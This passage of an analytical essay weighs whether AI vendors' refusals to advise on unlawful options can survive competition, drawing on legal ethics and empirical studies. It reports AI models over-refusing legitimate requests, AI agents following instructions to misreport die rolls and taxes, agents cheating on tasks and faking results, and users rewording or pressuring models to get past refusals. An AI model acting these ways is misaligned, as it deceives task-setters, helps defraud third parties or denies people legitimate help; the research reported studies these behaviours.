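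Rakoff disagreed. Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought settled the matter, and the exchanges were not confidential either. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found it a closer call whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Rakoff suggested that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it.

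Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. Heppner had also typed in things his lawyers had told him, and Rakoff held that this waived any privilege over that information. A manager who pastes a memo from the legal department into a public chatbot could lose the memo's privilege in the same way.

Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument too, because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the reports nor asked for them. However, *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?*, an article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq, describes civil cases in Michigan, Colorado and New York in which courts allowed people to claim work-product protection for material they had made with AI. The Colorado judge rejected the idea that people automatically give up that protection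 by sending information to an AI provider.

Those rulings would probably not help the manufacturer much. As Gunderson Dettmer points out, most concerned people representing themselves, and none extended attorney-client privilege to a chatbot. A firm still deciding whether to discharge its waste isn't preparing for a lawsuit, so its questions are ordinary business records that a court could order it to hand over.

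### Caution

If chats can end up in court, principals have a reason to be careful about what they ask. The legal department has another reason to prefer a restricted adviser, since it would much rather explain a log that ends in a refusal than one that ends in a discharge plan. A log that ends in a refusal could still be damaging, because it would show that the manager had asked and, if he discharged the waste anyway, could show that he had known it was illegal.

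Lawyers are urging caution. Gunderson Dettmer warns that company chats have already been quoted in court as evidence of knowledge, motive and intent. Mondaq's *Is Your AI Chat History Discoverable?* describes a hypothetical case in which a supervisor asks a chatbot how to "document a problem employee before firing her", and a court reads the exchange in the discrimination case that follows. The article advises employers to tell managers that such conversations are not private.

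This is evidence of what law firms recommend, not of whether executives now ask fewer awkward questions, and law firms earn money when clients consult them. Kim and Heppner both typed their questions in 2025, before either ruling, so their behaviour doesn't show how people respond to the risk. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the exchange in which he learned that the earnout would be hard to cancel. Other people who worry about records may also delete them and carry on with their plans.

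### Private models

A principal could instead ask its questions somewhere that feels safer. The usual advice to companies is to use a closed business account, under which the vendor promises not to train on the customer's data or share it. The vendor still runs the model and can restrict what it produces, so the customer remains subject to the norm. A company that runs an open-weights model on its own servers can avoid both the norm and the vendor's logs.

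Heppner used a public service, and Rakoff's ruling did not settle what happens with more private ones, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, points out. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning also applies to some business services when they let non-lawyers ask legal questions. This uncertainty gives a nervous company some reason to keep everything on its own machines.

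The evidence that companies are moving for this reason is indirect. Lawyers recommend closed systems to protect legitimate confidences, and Nadella recommends private ones to protect business know-how. Neither recommendation shows how many firms want privacy to plan something unlawful. A firm with that motive would be unlikely to announce it, and could truthfully say it was following Nadella's advice.

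Using a private model also conceals less than a company might expect. The FBI got Heppner's documents from his home, without needing Anthropic's logs. Kim deleted the chat about cancelling the earnout, but the court could still read ChatGPT's answer because he had repeated it to Park in a message on the company's Slack. People who plan something together have to tell each other about it. The company's own logs may also be evidence, and once it expects a lawsuit it may have a duty to keep them.

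A firm planning years of illegal discharge could still benefit from escaping a vendor's supervision, if the private model is good enough to be useful. A firm that mainly fears a court order gains much less from doing so.

### Unapproved tools

A company can buy a restrained adviser, but its staff may still use something else. If the approved adviser declines to discuss illegal discharge, a plant manager can ask a chatbot on his own phone. He doesn't need a budget or permission, and the legal department won't know unless he tells someone.

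Employers and their advisers expect some employees to use personal AI accounts for work. Gunderson Dettmer warns against these accounts and tells companies to keep sensitive material out of unapproved tools. Microsoft recommends giving staff approved spaces to experiment in. Such warnings suggest that the practice is common enough to worry about, but they don't show how common it is or how often employees turn to it after a refusal. An employee may use a personal account because it is quicker, or because the company hasn't bought anything better. Heppner used the free version of Claude, and there is no sign that any other adviser had turned him away.

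Staff use of unapproved advisers weakens the norm's effect on behaviour far more than it weakens the norm's commercial support. The vendor of the approved product keeps its contract, as it does when a principal takes a single awkward question elsewhere. The company's legal department may be content too, since it can show a regulator that it chose a careful product and told staff to use it.

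## The view that advisers should describe unlawful options and refuse only to assist

On a third view, competition will mostly remove badly drawn restrictions that cause over-refusals, and a narrower norm can survive. Under that norm, an adviser would describe unlawful options and their consequences, and refuse only to help carry them out. A company that buys a restricted adviser now pays for its over-refusals as well as its restraint. In the example of the company with 2,000 employees, the over-refusals alone cost $200,000 a year.

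The commercial case is clearest for the vendor that faced many permissive rivals. It lost 15% of its 1,000 clients because of its norm, which had to avoid $2.2m of liability a year to be worth keeping. Suppose two-thirds of the clients who left wanted harmless help or plain information about the law, and only a third wanted plans for breaking it. A vendor that refused only the plans would lose 5% of its clients, worth $1m. If the 4% who value restraint still stayed, the norm would need to avoid only $0.2m of liability. Most of a vendor's liability probably comes from the plans, which it would still refuse.

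The two-thirds figure is invented, and some cautious buyers might leave an adviser that discusses fines and inspections with plant managers. But the calculation shows why someone could expect fierce competition and still expect part of the norm to last.

### Widening the client's choices

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes different ways for a scientist to advise a decision-maker, using the example of a visitor who asks where to eat in an unfamiliar town. An "issue advocate" narrows the choice by steering the visitor to one restaurant. An "honest broker" widens the choice, or at least makes it clearer, by describing everything on offer and letting the visitor decide. Pielke objects to advocates who present their preferred option as though the science left no other, but not to open advocacy.

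An AI adviser that leaves out unlawful options without saying so is a little like that second kind of advocate. A manufacturer that receives a list of lawful ways to treat its waste may assume the list is complete. The adviser could avoid misleading its client by stating that it covers only lawful options, which costs the vendor almost nothing.

Pielke's argument applies only partly to a manufacturer, because he is mainly concerned with advice on public policy. A government that likes an unlawful option can often change the law, but a manufacturer can't, and the people downstream have no say in its decision. His book supports describing the river option but gives no reason to help with it.

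### The rule for American lawyers

Lawyers have long had to draw this line. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer to counsel or assist a client in conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but it allows the lawyer to "discuss the legal consequences of any proposed course of conduct". States adopt their own versions of the rule. The comments on Minnesota's version allow a lawyer to give an honest opinion about the likely consequences of a client's conduct, and accept that a client's later crime does not by itself make the lawyer a party to it. They distinguish analysing questionable conduct from recommending ways to commit a crime "with impunity". They also bar the lawyer from suggesting how to conceal such conduct once it is under way.

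The rule permits an adviser to state the consequences of a crime, but forbids recommending or helping with it. It covers only crime and fraud, so it is narrower in one respect than the AI vendors' rules. A lawyer who advised Krafton to break its contract with the games studio's sellers would not have violated this rule.

Lawyers must also sometimes question a client's intent, whereas OpenAI tells its models never to do so when deciding whether to refuse. In Formal Opinion 491, the ABA accepts that clients are generally entitled to be believed. But a lawyer who knows facts that make it highly probable that a client wants help with a criminal or fraudulent transaction must inquire further. Lawyers can be freer with information partly because they have to find out more about who is asking.

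### Where information becomes help

In *Counseling at the Limits of the Law*, Pepper (1995) asks what a lawyer should do when accurate information about the law will probably help a client to break it. One of his examples closely resembles the waste problem. A regulation forbids factories to discharge more than 0.050 grams of ammonia per litre of waste water. The client owns a rural plant, where removing the ammonia would be expensive. Her lawyer knows that officials ignore discharges up to 0.075 grams per litre, rarely inspect rural plants, and usually give a warning before imposing a penalty. Pepper considers several ways to decide how much of this the lawyer may tell the client.

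| Possible limit on advice | What the owner could learn |
|---|---|
| Written law only | The limit is 0.050 grams |
| Nothing about the chance of discovery | Officials ignore up to 0.075 grams, but not that inspections are rare |
| Public information only | Whatever the industry already knows about enforcement |
| Nothing that would assist a serious moral wrong | Probably all of it, unless the discharge would do serious harm |

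Each limit has drawbacks. A lawyer confined to the written law could hardly explain a contract, since much of contract law concerns what happens to people who break one. A ban on discussing the chance of getting caught would stop tax lawyers from mentioning audit rates, which they do routinely. Pepper finds the last limit the most useful, especially combined with the line between criminal and civil law, but admits that people disagree about what is seriously wrong. He would stop lawyers from giving information that a client will probably use to do something clearly illegal that is also, by clear social consensus, seriously wrong.

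Pepper reads Rule 1.2(d) itself more generously. Getting caught and getting punished are both legal consequences, so the rule's plain wording lets a lawyer discuss the chance of either. The drafters considered and rejected a ban on advice that a lawyer could reasonably foresee a client using to further illegal conduct. Pepper knew of no case of a court or professional body penalising a lawyer merely for giving a client accurate legal information.

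The rule can also be very permissive. According to Pepper, lawyers for American employers commonly suggested breaking labour law to defeat a union, because cases took years and the penalty was only back pay and reinstatement. These violations were neither criminal nor fraudulent, so the rule let lawyers recommend them as well as describe them. An AI vendor that copied the rule exactly would sell some advice that many people would find shocking.

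### Refusals that protect bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) offers evidence that current restrictions are badly drawn. The researchers used an AI model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In the control cases, the rule is fair and properly applied. In the others, the rule-maker has no right to impose the rule, the rule itself is unjust or absurd, it is applied unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. The rule-makers range from national governments to landlords, employers and homeowners' associations.

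In one case, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The definitions behind the cases include the example of a city that makes residents sort their recycling into five categories and then sends it all to the same landfill. Automated checks rejected cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or in which the request involved something objectionable in its own right, such as forgery.

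Pattison and colleagues put the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. A separate AI judge sorted the replies, and two human reviewers agreed closely with its sorting of a sample of 200. Outside the control cases, the models declined 75.4% of all requests and 59.6% of those that didn't call for dangerous knowledge, such as how to hack. In more than half of the refusals, the judge found that the model had considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, though the human reviewers thought the judge too readily credited the models with this.

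The 75.4% figure doesn't measure how often models withhold descriptions of unlawful options or their consequences. Every request in the study asks for help, and the study counts a reply as declining if the user still can't do what they asked, even when the reply contains sympathy, general information or a lawful alternative. A model that explained the censorship law and the penalties for breaking it, but not how to evade it, would count as having refused, even though an adviser following the narrower norm would reply in exactly that way.

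The results from Pattison and colleagues suggest that models refuse some help that a lawyer could give. Defying a homeowners' association is not usually a crime, and Rule 1.2(d) would not stop a lawyer from assisting with it. The researchers varied the legality of the conduct across their cases but don't report separate refusal rates for lawful and unlawful conduct, so the share of refusals that concerned lawful acts is unknown.

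A vendor could not fix the problem simply by making its model refuse less. Grok-4 was the most helpful model, assisting with 58.0% of requests to get round bad rules, but it also assisted with 33.5% of requests to get round good ones, compared with an average of 4.2% across all the models. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than 10.8% of requests about bad rules. Gemini and Claude models did best at telling the two apart, but none combined frequent help against bad rules with rare help against good ones. Clients therefore have some reason to prefer Grok whether they have a legitimate complaint about a rule or only find it expensive.

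### Refusing less without helping more

The narrower norm is commercially attractive only if a vendor can reduce over-refusals without giving more help to people who intend harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weights models. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. One of their tests, OR-Bench, contains about 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 harmful ones.

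| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas give the range of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) as 0.26% to 40.70%, although their detailed results include several models below 0.26%. Across the 21 models, over-refusal had almost no relationship with harmful compliance (r = −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 none). The Qwen models made very few errors of either kind, so at least on these prompts, a developer can block harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones.

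But a correlation across models doesn't show what would happen if one vendor relaxed one model. For example, two developers could each have a strict and a lax version of a model. The more skilled developer's lax version refuses 2% of harmless requests and helps with 6% of harmful ones, while its strict version refuses 6% and helps with 2%. The less skilled developer's lax version refuses 6% and helps with 10%, while its strict version refuses 10% and helps with 6%. The correlation across the four models is zero, because the difference in skill between the developers offsets the trade-off within each one. Yet either developer, by switching from its strict version to its lax one, would refuse four fewer of every hundred harmless requests and help with four more of every hundred harmful ones.

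A vendor can refuse fewer requests by loosening its restrictions or by getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. The second approach avoids the extra harm that looser restrictions would cause, but it takes skill, money and time. A vendor that is losing clients quickly may loosen its restrictions instead.

The figure of −0.032 also depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that did very badly on both measures. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.40 for the other 20 models, which is a moderate trade-off, though 20 models are too few to rule out chance. Pattison and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues, who created OR-Bench, had found a strong correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety and its over-refusal across 32 models. Cui and colleagues compared the models' rankings, so a single extreme model could not have affected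 their result as much.

Harmful compliance was hard to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas used two AI judges, which agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (r = 0.356). They disagreed most about indirect help and answers with partial disclaimers, and an adviser that describes crimes without helping anyone commit them would produce many such answers. The models tested were also fairly old, and none was a hosted model from a large vendor. The study supports the claim that some developers can reduce both over-refusal and harmful compliance, but it can't show that any vendor could do so under commercial pressure.

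### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to build something like this distinction into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a shift from refusal training to safe completions. Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable and then answer or decline, which works badly for questions that both a safety inspector and a polluter might ask. Safe-completion training teaches it to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards direct and indirect help and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity.

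Such a model might explain that discharging the waste into the river is illegal, describe the penalties and suggest cheaper ways to treat it, while leaving out anything the manufacturer could use to avoid inspectors. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because one vendor improved both safety and helpfulness. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable. OpenAI's controlled experiments also favoured safe completions over refusal training, which makes it less likely that greater capability explains the whole improvement.

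*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes how a refusal reads but not what the model refuses. A vendor could adopt this method without giving clients any more information about unlawful options, so a more courteous refusal does not necessarily mean that the model refuses less.

Safe completions shift attention from the user's intent to the content of the answer, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* still requires a refusal when a user reveals an illicit purpose. They also seem inconsistent with GPT-5.4's low scores in *Blind Refusal*. If OpenAI trained that model in a similar way, the study may have counted many of its informative answers as refusals. The norm of refusing only to assist also needs clients who will accept such partial answers.

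### Whether a ranked comparison is already help

The hardest case is an adviser that ranks the unlawful options by cost and gives the odds of detection, but never writes a plan. The objection is that this is already assistance. A burglar who learns how often the police patrol a street has received help, even if nobody tells him to break in. Pepper uses almost this example and agrees that a lawyer should not supply the information. Pepper also quotes the philosopher David Luban, who sees no difference between telling a factory that it can ignore rarely enforced pollution limits and telling a client to ignore the law against murder if he can avoid being caught.

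The objection is stronger in some ways when the adviser is an AI system. A lawyer tells a few clients what he has heard about inspections, and he may talk some of them out of breaking the law. An AI system could use public records to estimate the odds of inspection for every factory in the country, and any owner could ask for them. Enforcement that relies on firms being unsure of those odds would then be less effective.

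Defenders of the narrower norm can reply that businesses already get this analysis from lawyers. In *The Lawyer As Accomplice*, Yablon (2019) describes companies that treat breaking the law as one more business risk. They estimate the likelihood and size of the penalties, and expect their lawyers to advise on the costs, dangers and effectiveness of evading or violating the law. His examples include cannabis businesses, Uber and Airbnb. An AI adviser that withholds this analysis most hurts firms that can't afford such lawyers. Pepper has a similar worry about fairness, since access to the law shouldn't depend on a client's sophistication.

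Pepper replies to Luban that burglary and murder are plainly wrong, whereas a discharge slightly over the limit may harm nobody. But if the manufacturer's waste would poison people downstream, then under Pepper's own test the adviser could not give information that the manufacturer would probably use to go ahead. An adviser that applied this test would have to judge harm as well as legality, and clients would find its limits harder to predict than a flat ban.

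The reply also works better for the figures than for the ranking. An adviser that gives the $8m penalty and a published inspection rate is describing consequences, but one that puts illegal discharge first because it costs $1.6m comes very close to recommending it, even if the client chose to rank by cost. A vendor could reasonably allow the figures and refuse the ranking. The manufacturer would lose very little, since it could do the multiplication itself, and the vendor would have less to explain in court. The vendor would still refuse to write the plan that halves the chance of a penalty. That plan is worth $0.8m a year to the manufacturer, so even under the narrower norm the vendor would lose the clients who want to break the law and need help to do it.

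## Whether principals want unlawful options and leave when refused

The three views disagree first about demand. The first is right only if many principals want the withheld options enough to go elsewhere for them. According to the second, few will leave, and according to the third, most of those who leave will do so because of over-refusal. The vendor's loss of 6% or 15% of its clients in the worked examples was an assumption. Nobody has measured the real figure, but several researchers have measured similar quantities.

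### What people do after a refusal

Comparing how long people keep chatting after a refusal and after an answer would mislead a vendor, because people who send risky requests tend to stop sooner whatever reply they get. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem without running an experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer an identically worded one in another. For example, GPT-4 Turbo received the same request for a cartoon episode in which a girl hypnotises her cousin in ten conversations, and it refused nine times and complied once. If chance decides who meets a refusal, the two groups of users should otherwise be alike, and the refusal probably causes any difference in what they do next.

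Kireyev applied this to English conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, in these steps:

1. Keep the conversations whose opening message an automated filter scored as at least slightly risky.
2. Have an AI judge label the model's first reply as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user then sent another message.
4. Compare refused and answered conversations, adjusting statistically for the content and riskiness of the opening message, and check the result by pairing near-identical messages directly.

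Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev adjusted for what they were asking. Of 19 combinations of model and user group, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate.

| Model | Users | Change in chance of another message (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
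| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
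| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven of the 13 cases, refusals clearly drove some users away, lowering the share who wrote again by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. Because most users would have stopped anyway, this cut the number who continued by roughly a quarter to a half. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 31% would have written again after an answer, compared with 21% who did after a refusal.

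In the other six cases the effect could be zero, but some estimates are much more precise than others. The range for GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the table, is narrow enough to make an average loss of even one point unlikely. The range for GPT-3.5 Turbo is so wide that the effect could be almost anything.

The same model's losses also differed between groups of users. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 among a sample chosen for its risky requests. The second group may have been more used to refusals and readier to argue than to leave, even though they presumably wanted the risky answers more.

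Kireyev had an AI judge classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-blank messages, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to trick or bully the model into answering. Only 6.5% of messages sent after an answer used such tactics. GPT-3.5 Turbo users sent an empty message in 41% of their follow-ups, which made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused.

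A user who stays after a refusal has not necessarily accepted it. Users who are refused seem to first ask the same adviser again, and the vendor loses no clients when they do.

These findings do not carry over very far to a manufacturer weighing an $8m penalty. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026. The users were trying out free research sites, and many were enthusiasts or testers. Their requests included gangster speeches, role-play and attempts to talk the model out of its rules. Most importantly, Kireyev states explicitly that the method measures drop-off within a conversation, not the loss of an account. Someone who gives up on one question may return to the same vendor an hour later with another.

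### Votes between two answers

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a question, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. A trained classifier separated ethical refusals, where the model declines for reasons of safety, law or propriety, from technical ones, where it lacks the data or ability to answer.

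| Reply | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical warning, then an answer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal, all prompts | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal, prompt not flagged as harmful | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal, prompt flagged as illicit | 15% | 34% | 51% |

When people chose between an ethical refusal and a normal answer, they preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. People prefer answers to refusals, and they mind a refusal on ethical grounds more than one made because the AI can't do the task.

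Chatbot Arena voters give up almost nothing by switching models. The rival's answer is already on the screen, there is no contract to cancel, and nobody will use the vote as evidence in court. In the earlier switching condition, *Q*, *S* and *L* are all zero, so a voter will favour the permissive model if the withheld answer is worth anything to them. The votes therefore show that *V*, the value of what the adviser withholds, is often above zero, but they don't measure whether it is ten cents or the $0.8m a year that a discharge plan would save the manufacturer.

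Voters were more forgiving of refusals when the request looked unlawful. On prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as illicit, the refusal lost 34% of contests, against 55% on prompts with no flag. This is the most relevant row in the table, and it gives some support to the view that most principals will accept restraint. But it rests on 443 refusals, and more than half of the contests were ties. When one model refuses a plainly illegal request, the other often refuses too, which leaves the voter little basis for choosing between them. Some of the apparent tolerance may just reflect these ties.

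Pasch's data fit the third view better. Of 2,655 ethical refusals, 70% were responses to prompts that the tool had not flagged, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. That is close to the invented two-thirds in the example of a vendor that refuses only the plans, though it counts refusals rather than departing clients, and a tool of this kind will miss some unlawful requests. Replies that warned the user and then answered did far better than refusals, winning 27% of contests even against normal answers. Among ethical refusals, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher.

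Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes of the same kind to estimate how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger shares, but refused more. Their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for the risky prompts, and a uniform rule for all models could have returned some of that share to the proprietary ones. This fits the second view's prediction of a split market, in which a permissive fringe serves the requests that the leaders decline. However, the shares come from a model of how people vote on a free website, not from sales data.

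Lisk (2026) studied weekly usage from August 2025 to February 2026 on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many vendors' models through one connection. Customers switched much more readily among proprietary models, or among open-source models, than from one type to the other. Switching on OpenRouter is technically easy, so something other than inconvenience must keep customers with one type. Lisk studied demand in general, not refusals, but if the pattern holds for refused customers, a proprietary vendor risks losing more of them to a slightly less restrictive proprietary rival than to an open-source model with no restrictions.

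### Whether a partial answer is enough

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether people will settle for part of what they asked for. They collected 3,840 ratings from 480 Americans. Each participant was given a question to ask a chatbot and a motive for asking it. For example, the question might be about classic jokes, and the motive either to compile a coffee-table book or to find material to offend people. The participant then saw one of five kinds of reply and rated it.

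People liked full compliance best, whether their assigned motive was innocent or malicious. They liked flat refusals least. The least disliked way of refusing was what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable details. It lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave an explanation or offered a safer topic fell in between. The nine models the researchers tested rarely used partial compliance by default.

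This result supports the third view less than it first appears to, because partial compliance in the experiment was deliberately vague and never admitted to holding anything back. The researchers describe it as creating an illusion of compliance. An adviser that told the manufacturer about the penalty but openly declined to help with a discharge plan would perhaps be closer to the refusals with explanations, which people liked less. A manufacturer would also notice a missing plan faster than a participant would notice a missing joke. The participants were playing a part, had no stake in the answer, and saw each chatbot's reply only once.

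An occasional refusal may also do little damage when the adviser is otherwise useful. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions and answers each. Some answers were correct, some were false, and in most groups a few were refusals. On a five-point satisfaction scale, refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2, lower than answers that people recognised as less accurate. A short explanation raised the score to 1.9, but only when refusals were rare. Yet average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21 in the group that saw two explained refusals, compared with 3.38 in the group that saw none.

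Those refusals were due to a lack of knowledge, and the votes in Pasch's study suggest that refusals on ethical grounds would annoy people more. But a similar tradeoff is likely to apply to a company that uses its adviser all day for contracts, forecasts and hiring. It may resent the one refusal about the river without wanting to replace a service that handles everything else.

### What principals ask an agent to do

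People can prefer answers to refusals without wanting to break rules. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring whether they want to break them. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had an agent do it. How they instructed the agent made a large difference to how honestly the rolls were reported.

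| How the participant did the task | Share choosing full honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Wrote instructions in ordinary language | about 75% |
| Picked example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The ordinary-language figure comes from 390 people who instructed both a human and a machine, and the other figures come from two experiments with about 1,400 people in total. The dial results slightly overstate cheating, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating, but the trend is still clear. Köbis and colleagues explain it by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. A person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to write a request they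 know is dishonest, such as "report a six whatever you see".

A manufacturer that asks for the cheapest way to deal with its waste has in effect turned the dial to profit, without asking for anything illegal. An adviser that replies with "discharge into the river (illegal)" removes the vagueness that made the request comfortable. Some principals who would have gone along with a plan that quietly cut corners may not want the unlawful option once they have to choose it from a list. Demand for advisers that list unlawful options could therefore be smaller than demand for advisers that are just not strict about the law. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test labelled options, but it follows naturally from the researchers' explanation.

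In a second version, participants earned money, and an agent then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants wrote 1,390 instructions for human and machine agents. About 78% were to declare everything, 12% to declare part and 10% to declare nothing. On average, participants intended machine agents to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%). In the die-roll task, there was no evidence of a difference between human and machine agents when people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

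So perhaps a quarter of people ask for some cheating when they have to put it into words. That exceeds the share of clients whose departure ended the norm in the worked example. But the participants were playing for at most 60 cents, with no inspector and no penalty. Real principals have more to gain and much more to lose, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

### What the agents did

The better-known result from these experiments measures agents' compliance, not principals' demand for dishonesty. When principals asked for complete dishonesty, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task, where Llama complied 79% of the time and each of the others 98%.

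In the tax task, 35% of the human agents and 35% of the machine agents declared all the income despite being told to declare none. Another 39% of the humans declared part of it and 26% declared none, whereas 61% of the machines declared none. Among agents that were not fully honest, most humans followed the order only in part, while most machines followed it completely.

This obedience removes the reason to switch, because a principal who wanted small-scale cheating in these experiments could get it from the leading vendors' ordinary models. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective way to restrain the models was to add a blunt ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's own instructions. A general reminder about fairness left the three newer models mostly complying with requests to cheat. A company that wanted its staff's adviser to refuse could add a similar ban, but it would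 have to know in advance which misdeeds to prohibit.

It is hard to say whether current models are as obedient. Two studies measured cheating by newer models, but neither repeated the experiment. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), seven models worked in teams on a task that tempted them to cheat. With a silent teammate, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine agents on a range of tasks and reported cheating rates from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Cheating often fell considerably when the agents were told not to cheat, but it did not reliably stop.

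Nobody had asked these agents to cheat, and an agent that fakes its results is usually deceiving the person who set the task, which is unlikely to appeal even to a dishonest principal. The results are still relevant because models from different vendors now behave very differently when cheating would help them, so it would be unsurprising if they also differed in how they respond to dishonest orders. If they do, a principal refused by one model might find another that complies.

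### Choosing an adviser

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the agent. Köbis and colleagues also ran a side study in which principals chose an agent, human or machine, after seeing a record of each one's past die-roll reports. Principals preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

This is probably the best experimental evidence for the first view. Someone who hires an agent with a record of sixes doesn't have to ask for anything improper, just as a firm can choose an adviser known for being "practical" without mentioning the river. If unrestricted advisers acquired a reputation, principals could select them in the same deniable way. The weakness is that cheating in this task earned a few extra cents, the researchers bore the loss, and nobody faced a penalty.

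Surveys suggest that taxpayers, who do face penalties, tend to prefer cautious advisers. Hite and McGill (1992), in *An Examination of Taxpayer Preference for Aggressive Tax Advice*, found that American taxpayers on average did not favour aggressive advice. They tended to agree with cautious advisers and disagree with aggressive ones. Sakurai and Braithwaite (2003), in *Taxpayers' Perceptions of Practitioners*, asked Australians about their ideal tax adviser. The most popular choice was someone honest, low-risk and easy to deal with, rather than an expert in aggressive tax planning.

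"Aggressive" advice in this field usually means claiming something that the law leaves in doubt. If most clients avoid such advice, they should be even less willing to take advice that is plainly unlawful, and the second view is right about the typical customer. But people answering a survey have reason to present themselves as honest, and these were mostly ordinary taxpayers with simple affairs, who would rather avoid trouble than claim a doubtful deduction. A company with a $3m treatment bill has more money at stake. The first view also doesn't depend on the typical customer, since 15% of clients could leave even if most prefer caution.

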